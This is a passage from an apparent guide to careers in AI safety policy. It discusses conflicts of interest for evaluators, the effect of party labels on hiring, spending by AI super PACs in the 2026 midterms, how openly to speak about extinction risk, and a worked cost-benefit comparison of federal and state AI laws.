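| No donors with stakes in AI companies | A donor's investments or agenda | May leave evaluators dependent on company fees |
| Cooling-off period for former company staff | Old loyalties and hopes of returning | Excludes scarce experts |
| For-profit evaluators only | None of these directly | Excludes METR and makes fees more important |
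| No shares in the company under review, and no pay tied to results | Direct financial gain | Misses friendships, donors and future jobs |
| Pay from a common pool | Dependence on one company's fees | Somebody has to collect and distribute the money |

Pooled funding is the most promising of these options. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would still need a legal right to access the models, and preferably someone other than the company would choose the evaluator. The July FRONTIER Act would grant that access but let each company choose among licensed evaluators.

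A narrower rule on past jobs would exclude fewer experts. For example, former Anthropic employees could be barred for a time from evaluating Anthropic but allowed to work on Google's models. They would have to give up their Anthropic shares first, since a harsh report on a competitor could make those shares more valuable. That may be hard to do. Koivula and Tlaie note that employees usually can't sell their shares for some time after getting them.

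Before she resigns, an engineer who wants to move from a frontier company to an evaluator should find out when she can sell her shares. She should also ask what work the evaluator could give her if a cooling-off rule passed, because the rule might let its current staff keep their licence but stop her from joining them yet.

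## Party loyalty and past associations

An engineer who sells her shares in a former employer no longer has a financial conflict, but officials may still hold the old job against her. They may also consider her donations, her campaign work and the politics of her former bosses. 80,000 Hours warns that people with past ties to one party, including donations, are effectively locked into that party for many government jobs.

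### How people get a label

| Association | Jobs it makes easier to get | Jobs it makes harder to get |
|---|---|---|
| Work for a member of Congress | Other jobs with the same party, including appointments when it holds the White House | Most jobs with the other party |
| Paid campaign work | A job in the candidate's office, if the candidate wins | Most jobs with the other party |
| A donation to a candidate | Few | The other party's political appointments |
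| Pay from a donor with known views on AI | Think tanks and advocacy groups in the same circle | Offices that distrust the donor |
| Work for an AI company | Technical jobs | Senior posts under officials who are fighting the company |

The formal rules are less restrictive than the informal ones. Federal law forbids agencies from choosing civil servants by party. Under the Hatch Act, executive branch employees can't run in partisan elections, though most can donate and volunteer for a campaign in their own time. Staff at the NSA and some other security agencies face tighter limits.

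Appointees go through political vetting, and the White House can turn someone down over a donation or a former employer without explaining why.

Informal reputation is harder to check. A Republican senator can legally hire a former Democratic aide, but the senator's staff may not trust the aide with a draft. Even small donations can be easy to find. Campaigns must disclose the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in total, and the main online donation platforms report smaller gifts too.

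### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version from unnamed sources, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. Both versions could describe the same few days, but they differ on whether the White House or the department made the decision.

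The reason for Burns's removal is less certain than many retellings suggest. Transformer reports that the removal was "attributed in part" to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, without saying who attributed it. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* states as fact that Burns lost the job over his ties to the company, but names no source. The explanation is plausible, because the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, but it is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether the people who first approved Burns had thought about his past employer.

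His replacement, Fall, had a more useful association because, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. That job also gave him experience managing a large research office, so loyalty may not have been the only reason for choosing him.

The case shows that a job offer from one part of an administration may fall through if another part objects, even when the candidate is highly respected. Someone leaving a company for a senior government post should ask who has approved the appointment and have a fallback until the job is secure.

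The case is weak evidence that AI companies' former staff can't work in government. Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI, joined the centre under President Biden and was still there in the summer of 2026, though his job is less prominent than the director's and OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. A single case also can't show how many former Anthropic employees have got federal jobs without trouble. The timing may have mattered a great deal too, since Trump said only two months later that he didn't see Anthropic as a security threat.

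### Choosing a party or avoiding both

From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress, while a Republican will be president until January 2029. A Democrat can therefore compete for the new committee jobs but has almost no chance of a political appointment for two years. A Republican can seek an appointment now, but might lose it if a Democrat wins the 2028 election, and has fewer jobs to apply for in Congress.

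People who stay nonpartisan can work for agencies, the Government Accountability Office or a research organisation such as RAND, and they don't lose their jobs whenever the party in power changes. But they rarely set the direction of policy, as CAISI's testers found in June.

80,000 Hours notes that many people with government careers spend time at RAND and similar contractors when their party is out of power. This makes choosing a party less risky than it looks, although many others will want the same jobs after their party loses an election. Aides to members of Congress who lost in November, for example, are looking for work now.

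Staying out of party politics doesn't guarantee a neutral reputation. RAND is nonpartisan, but Ted Cruz demanded an explanation for its part in Biden's executive order. A researcher who has worked only at groups funded by Coefficient Giving might look like a Democrat to some Republican offices, even if they have never donated to a candidate.

Someone who already agrees with one party on most subjects has good reason to join it, because the most influential jobs in Congress and the White House are partisan. Someone who cares only about AI would probably be happier in a nonpartisan job, because a congressional aide also has to write about taxes and immigration. Pretending to share the boss's views on them for years would be miserable and dishonest.

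### The shortage of technical people on the right

Samuel Hammond observes that technical talent is scarcest on the right, which makes conservatives with technical skills unusually valuable. His organisation, the Foundation for American Innovation, is trying to increase their number. Transformer reports that besides its fellowship for conservatives, the foundation co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which invites more senior policymakers to dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

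Both programmes mainly teach AI to people who already have conservative credentials. That is probably easier than finding machine-learning engineers who want to work for Republicans, but a few weeks of classes won't teach someone to judge whether a safety test is any good. The trips could also leave participants relying on the companies for technical knowledge.

Republican offices do want this kind of help. Nathaniel Moran, for example, has looked for an AI fellow. In June 2026 Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote a letter supporting CAISI's research and copied it to the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA. Budd (2026) argued that more research by the centre's experts would strengthen American competitiveness. An aide who wants a Republican senator to defend AI testing may get further with that argument than with one about extinction.

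The 2026 midterms left fewer jobs in Republican congressional offices. Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). But a conservative who understands AI and gets one of these jobs may have more influence than before, since Democrats still need Republican votes in the Senate.

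### Campaign work and running for office

Working on a campaign can lead to a job in Congress if the candidate wins, and 80,000 Hours recommends it as one route. It suits people who can live on uncertain pay for a few months and don't mind spending most of that time on things other than AI. Campaign work immediately associates you with the candidate's party, whether or not the candidate wins.

Running for office takes much longer. The three 2026 congressional candidates best known for AI laws all built a record in state legislatures first. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, Manny Rutinel worked on Colorado's AI law, and Alex Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Unlike an aide, a member of Congress can choose which bills to introduce and whom to hire, but voters may reject a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

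### What the political committees spent in 2026

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists the group's main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, at $25 million together.

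Public First supports stricter AI rules and has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to the nonprofit behind it on condition that the money not be used on elections. Several Anthropic employees gave directly to the super PACs. One of them, Jan Leike, gave $100,000 to each party's super PAC. Giving to both avoids a party label, but it still associates the donor with a position on AI.

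| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Direct spending on federal races | $37.3 million | $26.4 million by its two party arms |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The totals and win records come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The $26.4 million figure is the sum of the amounts in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* as of 1 December. The totals are larger, probably because they include state races, general advertising and gifts to other committees.

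Leading the Future's better record doesn't show that its money was more effective, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

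Leading the Future made its biggest bet on a close general election in South Carolina, where it and a linked committee spent about $5 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

### How the authors of AI laws did

Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and groups that favour AI regulation spent more than $19 million supporting him, $15 million of it from Public First. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

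Both sides could claim that their money mattered. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous. The result is weak evidence of whether voters cared who had written the RAISE Act, because Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

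The race did cost the winning side money. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. In an article posted by Encode, Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, called the race "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Brockman's decision gives that claim some support, though people who have just lost an expensive race tend to make such claims.

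Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco in November. His opponent, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat and had Pelosi's endorsement, but conceded the day after the election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Wiener led by 55% to 44% in the partial count in KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. He was also well known for his work on housing and transgender rights, so his win isn't a clean test of AI as an issue either.

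Rutinel had the hardest seat of the three to win, a swing district in Colorado, and he made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican he beat. Rutinel's win shows that a candidate can campaign on AI regulation in a competitive district and win, at least in a very good year for Democrats.

### Whether AI safety is becoming a party issue

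By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good to society, according to the NBC exit poll. That is too many to come from one party. Even if 55% of voters chose Democrats and all of them held this view, at least a quarter of the remaining voters would have held it too. The real share of Republicans who held it is probably higher, because not every Democrat will have agreed.

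Voters can worry about AI without basing their vote on it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more than half of voters said AI had weighed heavily in their choice, but a larger share named corruption or the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Politicians have become more divided than voters, mainly over the AI industry. Democrats who won Senate races in Ohio and South Carolina attacked data centres and "Big Tech". *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Representative Greg Casar's promise to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". These attacks don't imply a position on loss of control. A member of Congress can oppose a data centre because it raises electricity bills and have no view on whether a model might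 escape from its developer.

The sponsors of current bills are a better guide to where the parties stand on catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act began with equal support from both parties, but the revised version has no Republican main sponsor. Of the other proposals waiting for the new Congress, only the AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act have main sponsors from both parties. Republicans have been more willing to support reporting and emergency shutdowns than required approval before release, although Celeste Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is an important exception.

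Campaign money could make the division worse. The only candidate Leading the Future spent money to oppose was Bores, a Democrat, and supporting him was Public First's largest expense by far. Outside his race, however, Public First put more into Republican contests than Democratic ones, even counting the $3 million for Wiener's committee. Its Republican arm spent $7.9 million, and its Democratic arm spent about $3.5 million.

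That effort to stay bipartisan had limited success, because most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. For example, Public First's Republican arm spent about $860,000 supporting Scott Singer in Florida, and he lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed in the primary. After an election like this one, a safety group can end up with mostly Democratic allies even if it spent carefully on both parties.

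Defeat may also push some Republicans towards regulation. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, quotes a conservative researcher who blames the defeat on the party's alliance with technology companies. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules even though Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on ads for him.

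AI safety is not yet a party issue the way gun control is, but the strongest bills are starting to look Democratic. Nobody has measured how much visible campaigning contributes to this. Campaigning probably does the most damage when candidates use AI risk to attack the whole other party, because an aide then has to ask Republican senators to support something their opponents have just used against them. An early sign of how partisan the issue is becoming will be whether Jay Obernolte or another Republican signs on to Lori Trahan's revised bill when she reintroduces it.

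## How frank to be and how much to ask for

An aide looking for Republican votes for an AI safety bill can talk about extinction or about competitiveness, as Ted Budd did when he defended CAISI. She also has to decide whether to push for a reporting rule or for a halt to frontier development. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one choice between being radical and being sensible. Someone can be open about fearing extinction and still ask for very little, or ask for a lot and give other reasons.

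The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, is frank and asks for a great deal. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI wants to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Paul Christiano, who now leads AI safety at CAISI, has been open about the danger but has asked for less. By 2023 he had publicly estimated a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover and about a 50% chance of doom overall. He supported responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards, or stop, as their models become more dangerous.

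Akash Wasil, who had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, was more reserved and also asked for little. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), he recalls that he typically didn't emphasise loss of control or superintelligence, though he included them in a longer list of dangers. Many aides asked whether he had draft legislation. He thinks he mostly got the staff to think about AI more and give it higher priority.

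Alex Sobel, a British MP, asked for a strong power in less alarming language. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the amendment defines an emergency by the threat to infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. Sobel supports ControlAI, a campaign group that talks openly about extinction, so he wasn't hiding his views. But an MP who worried only about the power grid could have voted for his amendment.

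### The case for saying less

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who now runs ControlAI's American work, and Gabriel Alfour described an argument they kept hearing from people in AI safety. By their account, these people thought a halt would be best but wasn't feasible, so they pushed for feasible proposals instead. They feared that officials would take them less seriously on those proposals if they sounded extreme, so they chose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

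This argument needs three things to be true: alarm costs credibility, credibility brings access, and access brings policies that reduce the risk.

Politicians behave as if voicing alarm about AI is risky. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares admitted that none of the members of Congress who had privately praised his book would endorse it publicly. The risk has probably fallen since then. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where members of both parties shared their own anxieties about AI and the discussion turned to existential fears. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. An aide who repeats their concerns is unlikely to seem eccentric, though Republican aides have a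 reason to be careful because President Trump has called AI doom a hoax.

The reaction also depends on who is speaking and when. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jacob Coxon's warning in September repeated what others had been saying in one form or another. It probably helped that Coxon was an insider and that the Hugging Face break-in was still recent.

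The link between credibility and access is plausible but hard to measure. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted about one meeting on AI between ControlAI and a British minister, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies. Ministers may avoid people who talk about extinction, but a group with about three policy advisers in Britain wouldn't expect many such meetings anyway. AISI's directors are a better example of the quieter approach. They built a reputation through years of technical work, then used it in November to give the prime minister a blunt warning, which he quoted to Parliament.

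The step from access to policy is the weakest. Someone who always talks about deepfakes may get only a law on deepfakes. A commenter on Wasil's account recalled a person who was gaining influence in government but left for research because people working on AI governance had few policies for them to push for. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, says he has watched friends spend years raising AI-enabled bioterrorism with officials without getting anything that would prevent superintelligence. He concedes that the solutions overlap a little. An office that can make companies test whether their models help with bioweapons could later require tests for loss of control, but someone would still have to direct it to do so.

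### The case for saying it plainly

Officials can't act on a danger that nobody tells them about, and hedging can mislead them about how serious it is. If an expert who fears extinction asks only for annual safety reports, a legislator could reasonably conclude that the problem is mild.

Soares thinks this happened with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. Afterwards he noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a favour to its biggest companies, which suggested to him that they hadn't understood what the bill was for. A friend who helped draft it drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares admits that they each took the same events as support for what they already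 believed.

Leahy and Alfour go further and say that hiding one's beliefs is lying when it predictably leads others to believe something false, even if every sentence is true. They also argue that silence makes honesty harder for everyone else. People kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt, which made it easier to dismiss them as a fringe.

This accusation assumes that many of the quieter people secretly agree with Leahy and Alfour, but a modest request is poor evidence that someone is hiding their views. Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but he also thought this would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter put the chance of doom at roughly 35%, but thought good scaling policies could bring it below 5% if a regulator required them.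 Someone who believes that can honestly ask for a regulator instead of a halt.

ControlAI wasn't very open early on either. Until October 2023, its campaign website didn't list who ran the campaign. That month, it sent a truck around Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano's estimates, with a slogan attacking responsible scaling. One of Christiano's colleagues saw this as an attack on him, while others thought it was normal advocacy.

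OliviaJ partly defends the quieter approach in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. OliviaJ used to make a very similar complaint, but became more sympathetic to people working with the government after moving to Washington.

Besides affecting credibility, frankness may contribute to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a violent attack linked to fears about AI may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Someone who tells the public that everyone may die should also tell them what they can usefully and peacefully do about it.

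Much of this conflict is avoidable in a meeting with an official. An aide who defends a reporting rule on everyday grounds misleads her boss only if she implies that it would also deal with the danger she actually fears. Beall (2025) combined the two approaches in testimony to a House committee, describing a commercial race with China and then a separate race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time and our own creation". He addressed a subject the committee already cared about without leaving out the existential risk.

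### What happened when ControlAI asked

ControlAI has the best figures on what happens when a group talks to legislators about extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez explains that she cites the 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She then hands the legislator the list of signatories to read. She doesn't begin by asserting that AI could kill everyone, because legislators would have no reason to believe her.

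She also asks British legislators to sign a short statement that mentions extinction. When she first showed it to MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign a statement that used that word. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. García Martínez reports 140 first briefings and more than 100 supporters by February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. According to lgonza, the campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of those who had not supported the campaign before their meeting went on to sign.

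The MPs who predicted that nobody would sign were wrong. But the figures don't show that frankness works better than reticence, because nobody has briefed similar legislators about misuse or jobs instead, asked them to sign an equivalent statement and compared the results. The legislators who accepted a meeting were probably more interested than those who ignored the invitation. The signing rate also rose over time, and García Martínez says recruitment became much easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, when members began introducing colleagues. A less frank campaign might also have benefited from such introductions.

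lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns instead. ControlAI signed up 125 parliamentarians in 16 months. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to reach 246, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, got 87 MPs in about a year. This is good evidence that ControlAI recruits quickly for its size. It says little about frankness, since none of the other campaigns was about AI. lgonza and a co-writer also belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they disclose.

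The statement is milder than the totals suggest. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have warned about extinction, so signatories don't have to say they expect it themselves. The next part does commit them to the view that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. But the only request is that the government deliver the binding regulation it has already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without going beyond the party's own position.

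The British campaign therefore tests frank language with a moderate request. In Canada, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks legislators to support an international ban on developing superintelligence. If as many Canadian legislators signed after a briefing, that would be better evidence that legislators can accept sweeping demands too.

Supporters have secured two debates in the House of Lords, and ControlAI helped with Sobel's amendment. The government later announced its own amendments on loss of control. ControlAI may have contributed to that decision, but so may the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's warnings.

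ControlAI has since expanded its briefings abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) counts 279 legislators and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed by March 2026. These totals measure effort, not how many people changed their minds or their votes.

MIRI's evidence is more anecdotal. Soares approached seven national security professionals about endorsing the book, and five praised it strongly. He acknowledges that most elected officials declined to comment. MIRI (2025) later reported that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking, but that it remained to be seen how much action would follow.

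### A modest law in exchange for stronger state laws

Suppose Congress offers a law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and in return bars states from demanding more. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was close to this, though it also required independent review. Whether a person who fears extinction should support such a bargain depends on what would happen without it. The comparison needs five quantities:

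- **F** is how much the federal law would reduce the risk.
- **S** is how much the state laws it replaces already reduce it.
- **G** is how much more a stronger state law would reduce it.
- **q** is the chance that, without the federal law, a state would pass that stronger law in time to matter.
- **L** is the effect on the chance of a much stronger federal law later, multiplied by what that law would be worth. It can be negative.

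The bargain is worth taking if **F + L** is greater than **S + q × G**.

One point here is a one-in-10,000 reduction in the probability of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the federal law is worth 3 points, the existing state laws are worth 2, and a stronger state law would add 10. If L is zero, the break-even q is 10%. With a 30% chance of a stronger state law, state legislation is worth an expected 5 points and she should oppose the bargain. With a 5% chance, it is worth 2.5 and she should support it.

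The political after-effects can easily matter more than any of this. Suppose a much stronger federal law, with mandatory testing and the power to block models, would be worth 50 points. If Congress learned enough from incident reports to make that law 4 percentage points more likely, L would be +2, and the bargain would break even against a 30% chance of state action. If Congress decided it had dealt with AI, and the stronger law became 4 percentage points less likely, L would be −2, and the bargain would be worth only 1 point, less than the existing state laws alone.

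Someone who expects the decisive choices to be made in 2027 should use a low value of q, because a new state law would probably come too late. A low q favours the federal law, but only if its duties start almost immediately. She would gain almost nothing from a clause that ends the pre-emption after three years, though it would be worth a lot to someone with longer timelines.

People who think only a worldwide halt would work may put F, S and G all close to zero, so for them nearly everything depends on L. They should care most about the clauses that would make the next serious incident public, and about whether the president could cite the law as proof that the danger is under control.

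The climate bill that failed in 2010 is a warning about this kind of bargain. Environmental groups and large companies had negotiated a plan to cap carbon emissions, and the House narrowly passed a version in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the bill's supporters had relied too much on deals between insiders. They had little organised support around the country when Republicans turned against the bill, whereas campaigners for health care reform, which did pass, had built a network across many states.

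A transparency bill negotiated mainly with AI companies could fail in the same way. But Skocpol studied only one bill, which also faced a recession and needed 60 votes in the Senate. Her remedy was to organise widely and offer ordinary people a visible benefit, such as a share of the money from carbon permits. That is an argument against relying on access alone, but it doesn't imply that advocates should use more frightening language or make the largest possible demand.

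In December 2026, people worried about extinction should first try for a federal floor through Lori Trahan's rewritten bill, which would leave stronger state laws in place. This would be better than accepting the bargain or keeping only the state laws. Republicans may still demand pre-emption in exchange for their votes or the president's signature.

García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential. Here, the scope of the pre-emption is essential, while the number of hours a company has to report an incident is mostly not. A reasonable minimum would be federal duties at least as strong as California's and New York's, pre-emption limited to those same duties, and a power for the Commerce Department to tighten them without a new law. If Congress refused all three, opposing the bill would make sense even for someone who normally likes compromise.

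### The bill to ban superintelligence

According to ethanelasky, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development is the only current federal bill that is much more ambitious than the rest. It has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president, but if it passed and worked, it would do far more than a transparency law.

*The current bottleneck is political will* gives some idea of how much more a strong policy might do. It cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a strong international agreement, with enforcement and a slowdown, would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. He now estimates a smaller reduction. An American ban would achieve less than an agreement, because developers in other countries could continue.

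Suppose the ban would lower the probability of extinction by five percentage points, or 500 points on the scale above. A campaign that raised the ban's chance of passing by a fifth of a percentage point would be worth 1 point, the same as the modest federal law's gain over the existing state laws before counting its after-effects. These numbers are invented too, and a small change in either could change which bill ranks higher, so they are a poor basis for telling everyone to work on the same one.

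Supporting a modest bill doesn't require opposing a ban. Even if the bill pre-empts state laws, a later Congress could still pass a ban. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team called a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on evaluating AI risks "an exciting step", while also proposing an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence by limiting the scale of AI training and prohibiting some research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

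A bill that can't pass now may still be useful after a disaster. ethanelasky wants advocates to have an ambitious bill ready for a larger warning shot, which fits John Kingdon's account of how specialists attach old proposals to new problems. Supporters of a ban also have to be frank. Advocates can defend a reporting rule by pointing to cyberattacks, but it would be strange to ask for a halt to an industry's main research without explaining that the research might kill everyone.

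Another hope is that the ban makes milder bills look reasonable. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) with two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical group, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison.

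However, the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical goals. Sanders and Casar have a radical goal but are using a conventional tactic, a bill in Congress, so the experiments give little reason to think that their bill will help Trahan's. The experiments also measured the opinions of the public, not of legislators, who have to worry about primary challengers and committee chairs. The results don't justify violence, which would be wrong and whose wider consequences the experiments didn't measure.

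The Sanders-Casar bill could also have the opposite effect. Neither main sponsor is a Republican, so a Republican aide may find it harder to support any AI bill that her colleagues associate with this one. On present evidence, the best reasons to work on this bill are thinking it is the right policy and wanting the text to be ready.

### Whether compromise changes people

Someone who spends years asking for small steps may start to believe that small steps are enough, or may still believe that a halt is necessary but lose the habit of saying so. Colleagues can't tell which has happened and will tend to assume that the person no longer worries.

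Wasil noticed some of this in himself. He wrote of "antibodies and subtle cultural pressures" that could stop him thinking about certain ideas and make him less able to act on them. 80,000 Hours says it can be hard to stay focused on AI safety at work when most colleagues have other priorities.

Alfour's *On lies and liars* describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Newcomers to a group raise many objections, most of them based on misunderstandings. A few are good, but acting on them would demand a lot of the group, so it finds answers that are just good enough to satisfy a newcomer. Over the years it remembers the answers that work best. The next honest newcomer raises the same objections, hears what sound like thoughtful replies, and later repeats them sincerely to outsiders.

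Alfour accepts that this can happen in any group, which would include the campaigners for a halt. A MIRI employee who doubts that a treaty is feasible presumably hears rehearsed answers too.

Nobody has measured how often policy work changes people's views about extinction, and the people it changes most may be the least likely to write about it. A change also doesn't necessarily mean their judgment has been corrupted. OliviaJ may have become more sympathetic to government insiders because of social pressure, or after learning from life in Washington how hard their jobs are. Wasil's views moved the other way. He later put more weight on explaining that AI could automate AI research and improve very suddenly, and he thought officials had become more willing to hear it.

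Most safeguards that people in the field use or recommend involve writing things down where others can see them. Christiano published a short account of his views on scaling policies, regulation and pauses, so readers can compare his views with his actions. Alfour recommends making important claims in public and committing to specifics. Wasil wants people who seek influence to be more explicit about their beliefs, their policy goals, and what they have won and lost. García Martínez's rule is never to change the message to please a party or avoid upsetting someone, since legislators will eventually tell each other what they heard.

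Before starting the job, an insider who has already listed what she would refuse to do could add a page with her estimate of the risk, the policies she thinks would be adequate, and the evidence that would change her mind. Once a year she could reread it with a friend who disagrees with her about tactics. If her estimate has fallen, she should be able to name what she learned. If it hasn't, but she no longer mentions it to anyone at work, she has probably become more cautious than she meant to be. Some government employers restrict what staff can publish, so anyone who wants the page to be public should post it before the first day.
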